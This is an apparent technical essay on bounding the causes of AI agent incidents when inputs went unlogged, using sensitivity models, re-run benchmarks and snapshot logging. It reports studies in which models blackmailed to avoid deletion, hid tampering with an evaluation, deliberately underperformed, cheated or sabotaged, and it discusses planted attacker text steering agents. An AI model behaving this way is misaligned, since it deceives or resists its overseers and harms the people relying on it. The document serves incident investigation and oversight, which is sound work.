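The bounding factor limits both how strongly the hidden input affects the action and how unevenly it is distributed. Tan's marginal sensitivity model (2006) limits only how unevenly it is distributed. *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding* (Dorn, Guo and Kallus, 2021) defines the model so that learning the hidden factors could multiply or divide a case's odds of receiving the treatment by at most Λ. Odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 12% means odds of 0.136. At Λ = 1, the hidden factors have no influence on who receives the treatment, and larger values allow more influence.

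In the 2,000 runs, the treatment is the memo. Knowing that a run had the hidden instruction may raise or lower the odds that it contains the memo. By Bayes' theorem, the odds change by a factor equal to the share of memo runs that had the instruction divided by the share of other runs that had it. Tan's Λ therefore limits b and its inverse, but not a.

Suppose Λ is 3. If the runs without the memo had contained it, their sabotage rate under the model would have been between a third of 12% and three times 12%, or 4% to 36%. Half of all runs did contain the memo, so the average rate if every run had contained it is between 8% and 24%. By the same reasoning, the average rate if no run had contained it is between 2% and 6%. The memo therefore raises the sabotage rate by 2 to 22 percentage points. The lower end reaches zero at Λ = 4, which agrees with Cornfield's condition.

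Rosenbaum's model is the version for matched pairs, in which analysts pair each memo run with a run without the memo whose recorded features are similar. They assume that hidden differences could make one run's odds of containing the memo at most Γ times the other's. At Γ = 1, both runs in a pair are equally likely to be the one with the memo, while at Γ = 3, one of them could have up to a 75% chance. The analysts raise Γ until hidden differences alone could, in the worst case, plausibly have produced the observed result.

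Suppose they form 1,000 such pairs. In 110 of them, only the memo run ended in sabotage, and in 20, only the other run did. The difference remains statistically significant (at the 5% level, in a one-sided test) until Γ reaches about 3.6. This figure is not directly comparable with Λ, because Tan's model compares each run with the average for runs with the same recorded features. Two runs that are each within a factor of 3 of that average could differ from each other by a factor of 9.

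### A strength limit for a single decision

The investigators of the deleted backup have one incident, and the missing page may have influenced the deletion directly. They need a limit on the odds of the action, but Tan's model limits the odds of treatment. This section therefore moves Λ to the odds of the agent's action. The strength limit Λ is then the largest odds ratio by which the missing input is assumed to have moved the action rate from its baseline. Because this is an adaptation, the published theorems about Tan's model do not automatically apply to it.

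Byun and colleagues offer a partial precedent. They used a variant of Tan's model, which limits how much hidden factors can shift the odds of treatment, to study how doctors allocated the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid. The treatment in their study was therefore itself a decision based on unrecorded information. Hidden factors as strong as important recorded ones could not explain the racial inequity they found. Their limit applies to decisions across a population of patients, not to the effect of one missing text on one decision.

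If the baseline rate is p, the highest rate allowed is Λp/(1 − p + Λp), and the lowest is p/(p + Λ(1 − p)). Working with odds keeps every result between 0% and 100%, whereas multiplying a 12% rate by 10 would give an impossible 120%. From the 12% baseline, the formulas give:

| Strength limit Λ | Lowest deletion rate | Highest deletion rate | Highest probability of necessity under monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
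| 1 | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 21% | 0.44 |
| 2.3 | 5.6% | 24% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4.3% | 29% | 0.59 |
| 5 | 2.7% | 41% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 58% | 0.79 |

The last column assumes monotonicity, meaning that the page never prevents a deletion. Under that assumption, the probability that the page was necessary could be as high as 50% once Λ reaches about 2.3, when the highest deletion rate is twice the baseline. A page that strong could overturn a finding that the agent would probably have deleted the volume anyway. Without monotonicity, no limit on the page's strength is enough to secure the finding, because even a page that leaves the rate at 12% could have been necessary.

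In the re-runs, the out-of-date page had an odds ratio of about 3.9 and the approval had one of 66. The finding therefore fails if the missing page resembled either of them. An investigator who sets Λ at 10 assumes that the missing page did not contain an approval like the one tested, and should state that assumption and give evidence for it.

If the model is no longer available, the baseline has to come from complete traces of similar decisions, and it may be wrong for this one. When the action is rare, an error in the baseline changes the tipping point only a little. Raising the baseline from 8% to 17% moves the tipping point from 2.2 to 2.5. The tipping point rises steeply as the baseline approaches one half, reaching 11 at 45%. If the agent takes the action in more than half of runs without any encouragement, then under monotonicity no missing input, however strong, can have reached a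 probability of necessity of 50%.

### Sharp bounds and recent refinements

A bound is sharp if the data and assumptions allow no narrower one. A wider bound is still correct, but it may lead investigators to call a case undecided when the evidence could settle it.

Ding and VanderWeele show that a hidden factor can always be constructed that brings the true ratio down to exactly the observed ratio divided by B. That factor may not fit the action rates in a particular set of data, and *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* derives a region in which the bounds are guaranteed to be sharp. In the 2,000 runs, the lower limit of 1.89 is attainable. The true ratio would equal 1.89 if every memo run and a third of the others contained the instruction, and if, without the memo, the agent sabotaged 6.4% of runs with the instruction and 1.3% of runs without it. The same construction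 can fail for a common action. If the rate without the memo were 60% and B were 2.12, the construction would require a rate of 127% in runs with the instruction but without the memo.

Earlier methods for Tan's original model often gave ranges wider than necessary. Dorn and colleagues derive sharp bounds on average effects. For yes-or-no outcomes, computing these bounds takes little more work than an ordinary estimate. The method is most useful when analysts adjust for many recorded features, such as the task, the tools and the length of the run, and use machine learning to estimate how these features relate to the memo and to sabotage. If some of those estimates are wrong, the method can still give a valid range, though perhaps a wider one.

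Sampling error adds to the uncertainty about the hidden input. Freidling and Zhao (2023), in *Optimization-based Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding using Partial Correlations*, study linear effects and warn that inserting estimates into the formulas for the bounds may produce an interval with no guaranteed confidence level. They resample the data many times and recalculate the range each time. For the bounding factor with fixed a and b, analysts can simply divide both confidence limits by B.

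*Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) extends Tan's model to treatments with more than two values, treatments that change over time, and effects that pass through intermediate steps. An analyst could use the extended model to study a memo that leads the agent to write a plan, which then leads to sabotage. But the model assumes that no hidden input influences both the plan and the sabotage, and an unlogged instruction could easily influence both. The model's limit can also vary between groups of cases. If only administrators could send unlogged instructions in some of the 2,000 runs, and the company kept a list of what they sent, the analysts could set a tighter limit for those runs.

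## Judging what strength is plausible

In the backup case, if the missing page never prevents a deletion, the finding against the agent no longer holds once the page could have multiplied the odds of deletion by about 2.3. A strength limit of Λ = 2 is close to that threshold, so an investigator who chooses it needs evidence for it. Statisticians often use benchmarking, in which they measure how strongly the recorded factors influence a result and use those measurements to judge how strong the unrecorded one might be. For an agent, investigators can take these measurements by experiment.

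### Benchmarks from complete runs

To adapt benchmarking to agents, the investigators collect complete traces of similar decisions, such as other occasions when the maintenance agent dealt with an old volume. For each trace, they re-run the decision many times with a single runbook page in place and many times with that page replaced by neutral filler of the same length, then calculate the odds ratio. Repeating this for many pages gives a distribution of strengths. Memories and tool outputs need separate distributions.

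Suppose the investigators test 40 pages and get the results below (invented figures, with a 12% baseline).

| Odds ratio of the page | Pages | Deletion rate | Share of pages | Share of deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 12% | 75% | 52% |
| 2 | 6 | 21% | 15% | 19% |
| 5 | 3 | 41% | 7.5% | 18% |
| 28 | 1 | 79% | 2.5% | 11% |

A limit of 2 covers 90% of all pages but only 71% of those that come before a deletion, because strong pages precede a disproportionate share of deletions. The investigators are examining this run because it ended in a deletion, so they should choose Λ from the last column.

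The measured ratios also vary by chance. With 200 runs on each side and a 12% rate, a page with no effect will show an odds ratio between about 0.55 and 1.8 in 95% of tests, so the pages with the strongest measured effects need re-testing, just as the strongest candidate texts do.

### Calibrated sensitivity models

*Calibrated sensitivity models* (McClean, Branson and Kennedy, 2024) criticises how researchers usually benchmark. Most researchers work out how strong a hidden factor would have to be and only afterwards compare it with the measured ones. They sometimes don't justify their choice of measured factors, and they rarely allow for error in measuring them.

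The paper's alternative builds the benchmark into the model by assuming U ≤ ΓM, where U is the strength of the unmeasured factors, M is the strength of the measured ones, and Γ is the largest ratio between them that the analyst allows. (This Γ is different from Rosenbaum's.) For an agent, it makes sense to measure both strengths as log odds ratios, so that an input with no effect has a strength of zero. If the benchmark page has an odds ratio of 5, the tipping point of 2.3 corresponds to Γ = 0.52, so a missing page about half as strong as the benchmark would overturn the finding. If the 95% confidence interval for the benchmark runs from 3 to 8, Γ at the tipping point could be from 0.40 to 0.76. McClean and colleagues show that allowing for this kind of error can make a conclusion look either more or less robust.

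They also admit that an analyst can abuse the method by picking benchmarks that make the required Γ look large. A page's author might use only trivial pages as benchmarks, so that any page able to overturn the finding seems implausibly strong. Both sides can guard against this by agreeing on the list of removals before anyone runs them.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), whom McClean and colleagues cite among the proponents of benchmarking, note that each way of measuring a recorded factor has drawbacks. In observational data, the hidden factor can also distort the benchmark. If managers who send an unlogged order to take services offline also tend to mark the ticket as urgent, the urgent mark will seem to cause what looks like sabotage, when the order actually caused it. Benchmarks from re-runs avoid this problem.

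### Published removals

Investigators who can't run the original model have to use results from other models as benchmarks. Several published experiments changed or removed part of an agent's input and counted how often the agent still took the action.

One of the largest effects comes from a test in which models threatened with deletion could blackmail someone to prevent it. The prompt told the models to consider the situation and "what that situation implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals." When Hopman and colleagues removed this instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, an essay on investigating AI misbehaviour.

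Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. One of the company's files revealed that its main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority, and the model warned the investors in 65% of runs. The researchers then changed the file, the instructions or the recipient. In a second test, DeepSeek R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted tampering with an evaluation. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, it often hid the tampering. It did this much less often when the note said an employee had done the tampering.

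In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused in all 18 transcripts, so "compliant" was always the wrong label. The prompt included one sentence warning that correctly labelled transcripts would be used to train future models not to refuse such instructions.

In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on business tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. In 43 cases they withheld one record the agent needed before it could properly act. The rates in the last two rows of the table follow from their paired counts. The odds ratios and risk ratios are calculated here from the published rates.

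| Model | Action | What changed | Rate before and after | Odds ratio | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Blackmail | Instruction to consider its goals removed | 86% → 18% | 28 | 4.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong label | Sentence on the label's use removed | 85.6% → 27.8% | 15 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Wrong label | Sentence on the label's use removed | 74.4% → 18.9% | 13 | 3.9 |
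| Claude Opus 4.8 | Wrong label | Line on the judge's role also removed | 18.9% → 15.6% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Hiding tampering | Employee named as the tamperer | 46.9% → 7.4% | 11 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Warning investors | Ethical content removed | 65% → 35% | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Warning investors | Sentence on the unsupervised workflow removed | 65% → 51% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Warning investors | Myanmar changed to Sweden | 65% → 59% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
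| Kimi K2.5 | Warning investors | Several factors removed together | 65% → 3% | 60 | 22 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Adding a warning | Recipient changed from board to landlords | 88% → 11% | 59 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Business action | Required record withheld | 98% → 52% | 37 | 1.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | Business action | Required record withheld | 84% → 47% | 5.9 | 1.8 |

Only three of the twelve odds ratios are below 2.3, the tipping point in the backup case. A single sentence can produce an odds ratio several times that large. An input as strong as the one in the blackmail test would raise the deletion rate from 12% to 79%.

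Other sentences make little difference, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones will matter. Deleting the line about the judge's role gave an odds ratio of only 1.3 for Claude Opus 4.8, but it cut Opus 4.7's error rate from 25.6% to 8.9%, an odds ratio of 3.5. A benchmark from one model may therefore be wrong even for closely related models.

A low token count also doesn't show that a missing text had a weak effect. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct choose between a harmful option and refusal by giving a single letter, and then act. When they inserted the letter for harm as the model's answer, it went on to take the harmful action about 98% of the time, compared with about 3% when they inserted the letter for refusal. Changing that one token gave an odds ratio of roughly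 1,500.

The odds ratios are less precise than they look. If the 90 calls to Mythos Preview in each condition were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its ratio of 15 would run from about 7 to 33. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calls reused the same 18 transcripts. For DeepSeek-V4, a single case makes a large difference to the ratio of 37. The agent acted in 41 of the 42 cases when it had the record, and if it had acted in 40, the ratio would be 18.

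### Carrying a ratio over to another case

Whether analysts use odds ratios or risk ratios matters when they apply a benchmark to an action with a different baseline rate. In the 2,000-run example, a hidden instruction that multiplied the sabotage rate by 4.8, as in the blackmail test, would have to be 19 times as common in the memo runs as in the other runs to explain the whole association.

But the blackmail rate was already 18% without the instruction, so no input could have multiplied it by more than 5.6. Sabotage was much rarer, so its rate could rise by a larger factor. If the hidden instruction instead multiplied the odds of sabotage by 28, it could raise the rate from about 0.5% to 12%, and it would need to be only 4.6 times as common in the memo runs. The hidden instruction therefore looks far-fetched if the experiment's risk ratio applies to sabotage, but quite possible if its odds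 ratio does. Neither ratio is certain to carry over, so analysts should report both results.

### Why the effects do not simply add

In one version of the funding email, Aditya and Gerson had already removed the strongest reasons to warn investors. They then changed the country, and also removed a sentence saying that earlier investor materials had described the client only vaguely. The rates of warning were:

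| | Company in Myanmar | Company in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about the vague description kept | 18% | 13% |
| Sentence removed | 19% | 3% |

Changing the country alone gives an odds ratio of about 1.5, and removing the sentence alone has almost no effect. Making both changes gives a ratio of 7.1. Either cue seems able to partly replace the other, so testing them one at a time makes both look unimportant.

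McClean and colleagues describe the same weakness in statistical benchmarks that leave out one variable at a time. When several variables carry similar information, removing one has little effect, so they suggest leaving out groups instead. In the backup case, the investigators might remove a runbook page that lists a volume as out of date and see no change because a ticket contains the same information. If the unlogged page in the incident was the only text with that information, its effect could have been much stronger than that benchmark. The investigators should therefore also test removing the page and the ticket together.

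Jaipersaud and Creager tested how closely effects add on the log-odds scale, where adding two effects means multiplying their odds ratios. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms and asked the model whether it would do the harm to save the goal. Giving each goal and each harm its own fixed effect explained 81% of the variation in held-out pairs, and allowing the two to interact raised this to 89%. Simple addition was a good approximation for one model answering with single letters, but it can fail badly for a particular pair of inputs, as the funding email shows.

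### What a removal changes

An edit can also fail to fully remove its target. In another of Aditya and Gerson's tests, DeepSeek R1 read that it would lose its arithmetic ability if it scored above 50%, and it deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. The researchers suspected that it had misunderstood what the user wanted. Adding a sentence that asked for an accurate picture of its maximum ability reduced the rate to 34.9%, an odds ratio of 2.8. More thorough changes to the prompt and the document reduced it to 4.2%, an odds ratio of 35. Both edits targeted the same misunderstanding, but in many runs the model noted the added sentence and still reasoned that it should do badly.

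Edits can also introduce new influences on the model's behavior. When the researchers turned a serious evaluation into a casual guessing game, the share of runs in which Kimi K2 Thinking cheated fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model also began to treat the game as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating and hid part of the effect of the casual framing. Reading the model's reasoning before and after an edit can reveal such problems.

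A text's effect also depends on how the agent receives it. Jaipersaud and Creager put the same conflicts in a simulated mailbox. The model took the harmful action in 45.3% of runs when the prompt stated that this was the only way to save the goal, 25.4% when it had to work this out from open messages, and 2.8% when it also had to find the messages. In most runs where it had to find the messages, it never reached a decision. Investigators who paste a page into the prompt may therefore see a much larger effect than the page had when the agent had to search for it. In a separate comparison, the harmful-action rate was 47.8% when the model described its next step in words and 73.8% when it had to make a tool call. A benchmark should deliver the text the way the agent originally received it and require the same form of response.

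### How far these experiments represent ordinary work

The published ratios probably overstate the strength of a typical input. Lynch and colleagues say they searched deliberately for failures and often tailored the scenarios to the models they tested. Aditya and Gerson likewise designed their tests to produce interesting behaviour with unclear causes. Researchers also rarely report sentences whose removal changed nothing. The blackmail result is from an older model, and Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since made substantial progress against that behaviour.

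The business tasks are closer to ordinary work because nobody chose them for misbehaviour, but the researchers still withheld a record that the task made decisive. Lin and colleagues also tried weaker changes. A cue that the task was urgent had no clear effect on how often any of the three agents acted, and neither did a warning that missing evidence does not imply safety.

When the record was still missing but the requester claimed that someone had already checked it and found it satisfactory, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8 acted in only 6 of 43 cases, down from 23. An investigator who guessed the effect from reading the message could easily have predicted an increase. The result is also a reason to doubt monotonicity for messages that resemble an approval.

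These experiments therefore show that large odds ratios are possible, but not how common they are. A company's own complete traces are a better guide to how common they are, provided nobody selected the traces for their outcomes.

### Text written by an attacker

Benchmarks from ordinary pages are a poor guide to how strongly a text could influence the agent if someone planted it to make the agent misbehave. An attacker chooses the words for their effect and may have tested them on the same model. Investigators who chose a small Λ for such a text would be assuming that the attacker failed.

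Even a low average success rate for planted instructions would not justify a small limit, because investigators see the cases where the action happened, and the average is a poor guide to the texts behind those cases. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action in 0.1% of runs, and attackers plant 1,000 different texts (invented figures). 990 of the texts have no effect, and 10 raise the rate to 90%. The agent will take the action after about 10 of the 1,000 texts, an average success rate of 1%. About 9 of those 10 texts will be strong ones, each with an odds ratio of about 9,000.

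Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, which probably reduces the number of strong texts, but a text that a model resists can still change what it does. The essay on warning shots describes a test in which researchers inserted false, defamatory claims about Anthropic into Claude Opus 4.5's search results. The model made up different results, and Anthropic traced this to training against planted instructions.

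If an outsider could have written the missing text, investigators should set no limit on its strength, but they can ask how likely it is that someone planted it. In the backup case, suppose that ordinary pages have an odds ratio of at most 2, while a planted page could make deletion certain. Under monotonicity, the page could be necessary for at most 44% of deletions if every page is ordinary. That maximum rises to 50% if 3.3% of the pages fetched in such situations are planted. The runbook's edit history and access permissions may therefore matter more than benchmarks.

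### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that the suspected cause could not have affected. If that outcome also looks abnormal, something else must be wrong. For a missing input such as the runbook page, the simplest negative controls are the actions the agent took before fetching it, since the page cannot have influenced them.

Comparing re-runs with recorded decisions can therefore serve as a negative control as well as a test of the restored setup. The investigators can re-run each of ten earlier decisions many times and list the actions that make up 95% of its re-runs. A recorded action should fall outside its list about once in 20 times. If three of the ten do, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that many only about 1% of the time. If the cause is a second missing input, a Λ chosen for the page alone is not enough to support the finding.

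Negative controls can also help with benchmarks. Investigators who remove a page about backups can check whether the agent's handling of an unrelated ticket changes. If it does, the edit may have altered the agent's general caution as well as its information about the volume. In similar checks, Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance report with a harmless file, and Kimi K2.5 never warned investors, whether or not the prompt included the sentence about the unsupervised workflow. That sentence therefore strengthened an existing reason to warn them but did not create one.

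For the 2,000 runs, analysts could compare what the agent did before any memo arrived. Suppose it skipped a required test in 6% of the runs that later received the memo and 3% of the others. The memo cannot have caused this difference, so the two groups already differed in some hidden way. If the hidden difference distorts the sabotage figures by the same factor of 2, the memo's risk ratio falls from 4 to 2. That is the lowest ratio that guarantees at least a 50% chance that the memo was necessary for the sabotage. But the distortion could be larger for sabotage than for skipped tests. An unlogged order to take services offline would produce apparent sabotage without affecting the tests, so equal rates of skipped tests would not rule out such an order.

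## Gaps spread over many steps, and which records narrow the range most

The investigators of the deleted backup are missing one page. In a longer run, inputs may be unlogged at many steps, and the possible effects of those gaps multiply.

### How gaps multiply

The probability of a sequence of steps is the product of each step's probability given what came before. Suppose ten steps of a run each have a missing input, and each missing input may have made its step up to twice as likely as harmless text would have. The sequence may then have been up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely with the real inputs as with harmless ones. An investigator who starts with even odds that someone steered the agent through the missing inputs could end up anywhere from 50% to 99.9% sure of it.

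Small effects also build up over a long run. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a set of engineering tasks to seven models, whose average runs ranged from 50 to 337 model and tool calls. If half of those calls were decisions, and a missing input could make each decision 10% more likely, it could make the full sequence of decisions about 11 times more likely at the shortest average length and 9 million times more likely at the longest.

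These figures are upper limits. Routine steps add little to the combined factor. If the agent takes a step 90% of the time with harmless text, no input can make that step more than 1.11 times as likely, and ten such steps allow a factor of only 2.9. The missing inputs may also raise the probability of some steps and lower that of others. If each of ten inputs were equally likely to double or halve the probability of its step, independently of the others, the combined factor would lie between a quarter and 4 in about two thirds of runs. A factor of 1,024 requires something that raises the probability at every step, such as an unlogged instruction that stays in the context throughout.

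### Hidden confounding in a series of decisions

Statisticians face the same problem in off-policy evaluation, which uses records of past decisions to estimate how well a different decision rule would have worked. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) study records in which the decision-makers knew something that nobody wrote down. The paper limits the influence of this hidden information with a number Γ, the largest factor by which a change in the information can multiply the odds of a decision.

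In the first constructed example, the decisions have no effect on the outcome. Γ is set at 4 for illustration, and a hidden coin toss settles whether a patient will recover. At each of ten visits, doctors give a useless treatment with probability 2/3 if the patient is going to recover and 1/3 if not. Among patients who received the treatment every time, those who recover outnumber the others by 1,024 to 1. An analyst would conclude that constant treatment almost guarantees recovery, and data from more patients would only make the analyst more confident.

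Namkoong and colleagues then assume that the hidden factor influences only one decision, at a known step. This is plausible when an expert makes a first judgement and staff then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. The analyst can use the records to work out how likely each of the other decisions was and correct for those exactly. The hidden factor then introduces only one multiplier of at most Γ into the calculation, whereas ten confounded decisions would introduce ten. Under this assumption, they derive a lower bound on the new rule's performance. They also prove that the estimate used to calculate the bound converges to the right value as data accumulate, provided that the statistical model has the right form and no relevant decision is too rare.

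One test of the method used simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A hidden illness affected only the first decision, whether to give antibiotics, with a true Γ of 5. The finding that early antibiotics helped remained valid up to Γ = 5.6, whereas with a simpler bound it failed at 1.75. To see why the two bounds differ, suppose 60% of patients given antibiotics recover and Γ is 2. The simpler bound halves that to 30% for everybody. The better method keeps the 60% for patients who got antibiotics and halves the odds of recovery only for the others, giving them a 43% chance.

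*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) reports less encouraging results, which depend mostly on whether the hidden factor persists across steps. In an eight-step navigation test with confounding only at the first step, the new rule scored −0.36 and the old one −0.50. If the hidden factor is redrawn at random at every step, the new rule's worst case is −0.41, still better than the old rule's score. The method of Namkoong and colleagues, which allows the factor to persist, gave a worst case of −2.39. The two methods define Γ differently, but the second bound remained useless when Bruns-Smith gave both the same value. Confining the confounding to one step therefore helps but does not guarantee a useful range.

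Namkoong and colleagues left open the case of two to five confounded decisions. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, derived bounds for processes that never end and whose hidden factors do not persist. Tan (2023), in *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies*, derived sharp and looser bounds for several periods. But according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), bounds with confounding at every decision still grow exponentially and are uninformative beyond a handful of periods for any realistic Γ.

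Gaps in an agent's logs often persist across many steps, since a memory or a standing instruction can stay in the context for the whole run. But investigators of agents have a major advantage over those who study doctors' decisions, because everything an agent's model receives passes through software that could have saved it, whereas a doctor's impression of a patient may never be written down.

### What a complete snapshot settles

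Zhuang and colleagues describe an agent's run with two formulas. The model draws its action at step t from a distribution that depends on the context at that step, c_t. The scaffold then builds the next context from c_t, the action and the tool's result. They use these formulas to design a tool that returns an agent to an earlier state, but the formulas also have a consequence for missing records:

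P(action | current context, everything earlier) = P(action | current context)

Earlier events can influence the action only by changing the agent's current context. If investigators have a complete snapshot of that context, they can re-run the decision from it and will measure the same action rate whatever the earlier gaps contained. Gaps before the snapshot therefore contribute a factor of 1 to the explanation of that choice, however many there are.

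Suppose the maintenance agent reads an unlogged page at step 3 and writes a note at step 9 that the volume is no longer needed. The scaffold then drops the old messages, and the agent deletes the volume at step 14. The snapshot from step 14 contains the note but not the page. In re-runs, the agent deletes the volume 60% of the time with the note and 12% with filler in its place (invented figures). The probability that the note was necessary for the deletion is therefore at least 80%, regardless of what we later learn about the page.

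The page still matters in deciding who is responsible for the note. If the page falsely called the volume obsolete, its author shares the blame, but if it was harmless, the mistake was the agent's own. Compaction raises the same question. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which automatic summaries kept on average only 17% of users' constraints. A snapshot taken after compaction can show that the agent acted without a constraint in its context, but an earlier record is needed to show that the user had stated the constraint and the summary lost it.

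The snapshot has to come from the step where the agent committed to its decision, which investigators can look for with Causal Agent Replay's point-of-commitment rule. A later snapshot may already contain a settled plan. Nobody knows in advance which step will be decisive, so the logging software must be able to reconstruct the context at every step.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that restoring the history helps reproduce failures. They recorded 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems and tried to reproduce each failure. Restarting the task from scratch reproduced the same failure in 68% of attempts. Replaying the recorded results up to the failing step, then running live from there, raised this to 81%. The improvement was 10 percentage points when they restored two or three steps and 26 points when they restored nine or more. Some of the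 remaining differences came from the model, which gave three different answers after identical histories. Others came from external services. For example, Wikipedia's servers answered the original request but rejected the repeated one for exceeding a request limit.

### Where the snapshot argument fails

The argument assumes that the snapshot holds everything that influenced the model, which is false if the server carries over hidden memory. Servers often keep a KV cache, which stores intermediate calculations on text already processed so that they don't have to be repeated. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of seven families of open-weight models in which calculations left over from a cancelled branch of a run changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the request no longer contained that branch's text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly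 where a server keeps a session open after a cancellation, and less where it reuses calculations only for exactly matching text. They recommend logging the cache and session identifiers with each action, or a flag if the server does not reveal them.

External state is a different kind of exception because it can change the effect of the model's choice, though it can change the choice itself only through the context. If an agent deletes every volume labelled "old", and somebody had put that label on the backup by mistake, the snapshot of the context explains the command but not why the backup was lost. Zhuang and colleagues therefore save the files in the agent's workspace along with each context. Their copies leave out files that hold secrets, and their tool cannot undo network requests or changes to outside services.

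The formula also assumes the same model, so an unrecorded change of model version defeats even a perfect snapshot.

### Gaps between agents

When several agents work together, an unrecorded message between two of them leaves a gap in both the sender's outputs and the recipient's inputs. Suppose a research agent reads a ticket and reports to a planning agent, which tells the maintenance agent that a volume is cleared for removal. If the logs omit that last message, investigators cannot tell what the planner said or what the maintenance agent received. A copy from either end fills both gaps. Copies from both ends would also show whether the software in between changed the message.

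Wang and colleagues found that logs record such links inconsistently, and some messages have no text to log. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) describes systems in which one agent passes its KV cache directly to another, so a snapshot of the text would miss the message.

The snapshot argument applies to each agent in turn. With a complete snapshot of the maintenance agent's context, investigators can trace the deletion to the planner's message. With one of the planner's context, they can trace that message to the researcher's report, and so on back. They need one snapshot for each decision in the chain, which is far less than the full history of every agent. If the planner belongs to another company that refuses to share its logs, they can still establish that the maintenance agent acted on a message from outside, but not whether the planner invented the clearance or passed it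 on.

### Ranking records by how much they narrow the range

A company that cannot keep everything can rank each possible record by this ratio:

(width of the range without the record − expected width with it) / cost

Keeping more records may take storage or money, or expose private data. In the earlier example of 100 incidents, recovering 20 of the 30 incomplete traces narrows the range from 30 percentage points to 10. If the agent's own disposition explains 8 of those 20 incidents, the range changes from 28–58% to 36–46%.

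If the investigators only want to know whether disposition explains more than half of the incidents, they can stop sooner if eight recovered traces point to something the agent read, because disposition can then explain at most 50%. Proving that disposition does explain more than half would take 23 traces pointing to disposition.

For a single incident, the records differ much more in value. The pages tested in the backup case gave deletion rates from 12% to 90%, a range of 78 percentage points. The table shows how much different records would have narrowed that range, assuming about four bytes per token.

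| Record | Points removed | Storage per run |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0 | A few bytes |
| Hash of the page, with no original kept | 0, unless somebody finds a matching page | 32 bytes |
| Version number, with old versions kept | 78 | A few bytes, plus one shared copy of each version |
| Text of the page | 78 | 3 kilobytes |
| Whole context | 78, and any other gap in the context | 28 kilobytes |

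In this case, the version number narrows the range most for the resources needed to keep it. Keeping the whole context seems to take a lot more resources than keeping the page alone, but it also covers gaps that nobody foresaw. The ranking changes as records accumulate, so the company should recalculate it after choosing each record to keep. For example, once the company keeps the text of the page, also keeping the version number doesn't narrow the range any further.

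More records can make a diagnosis worse if a language model has to read them all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* that models tend to identify the source of a failure less accurately as traces get longer. Showing them only the most unusual fifth of the steps, plus the steps directly connected to those, improved the accuracy of six methods by an average of 11.2 percentage points for identifying the responsible agent and 7.7 for identifying the step. This is a reason to filter what the model reads, but the full trace still needs to be stored so that the filter can select from it.

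### Snapshots, hashes and versioned indexes

Full snapshots need less storage than they seem to, because each context mostly repeats the one before. Suppose a run has 100 model calls and its context grows steadily from 5,000 to 104,000 tokens. Saving every context separately takes 5.45 million tokens. Saving each piece of text once, with a list of the pieces in each call, takes about 104,000 tokens, plus the lists.

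*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes an agent system built around a log of this kind, from which the software can rebuild the state of a run at any point. The system stores each model response under a hash of the entire request, including the model's name and the tool definitions. A replay returns these stored responses instead of calling the model, so it can check that the record is consistent, but it gives the same answer every time. To measure an action rate, investigators have to send the saved request to the model again.

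A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Any change to the text almost certainly changes the code, so a hash can confirm that a document is the one the agent read, but it cannot recreate a document that nobody kept. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) reports that in its own experiments, the software had rewritten the logs with empty lists of tool outputs for cases in which the agent's decision varied between runs. Hashes could not restore those outputs, so the researchers could not check whether the evidence had supported the least stable decisions.

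Hashes work well when a store keeps the originals. A versioned index does this for documents that many runs share, such as a runbook. Zhuang and colleagues do the same for an agent's files by saving the workspace at every step and recording in each log entry the versions before and after that step. A versioned index cannot help with a web search or a reply from another company's service, because the company running the agent does not control the source. The logging software has to save that text when it arrives.

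### The privacy cost

The case against fuller logs is strong. An agent's context may contain customers' messages, colleagues' files and medical or financial details, often about people who never dealt with the agent. Storing every context puts all of this in one place for thieves to find. Most runs never lead to an investigation, so many people bear the risk for a few cases. Shi and DiFranzo add that record-keeping can raise concerns about surveillance and meet resistance from staff, but a short summary may leave out evidence an affected person needs to challenge a decision.

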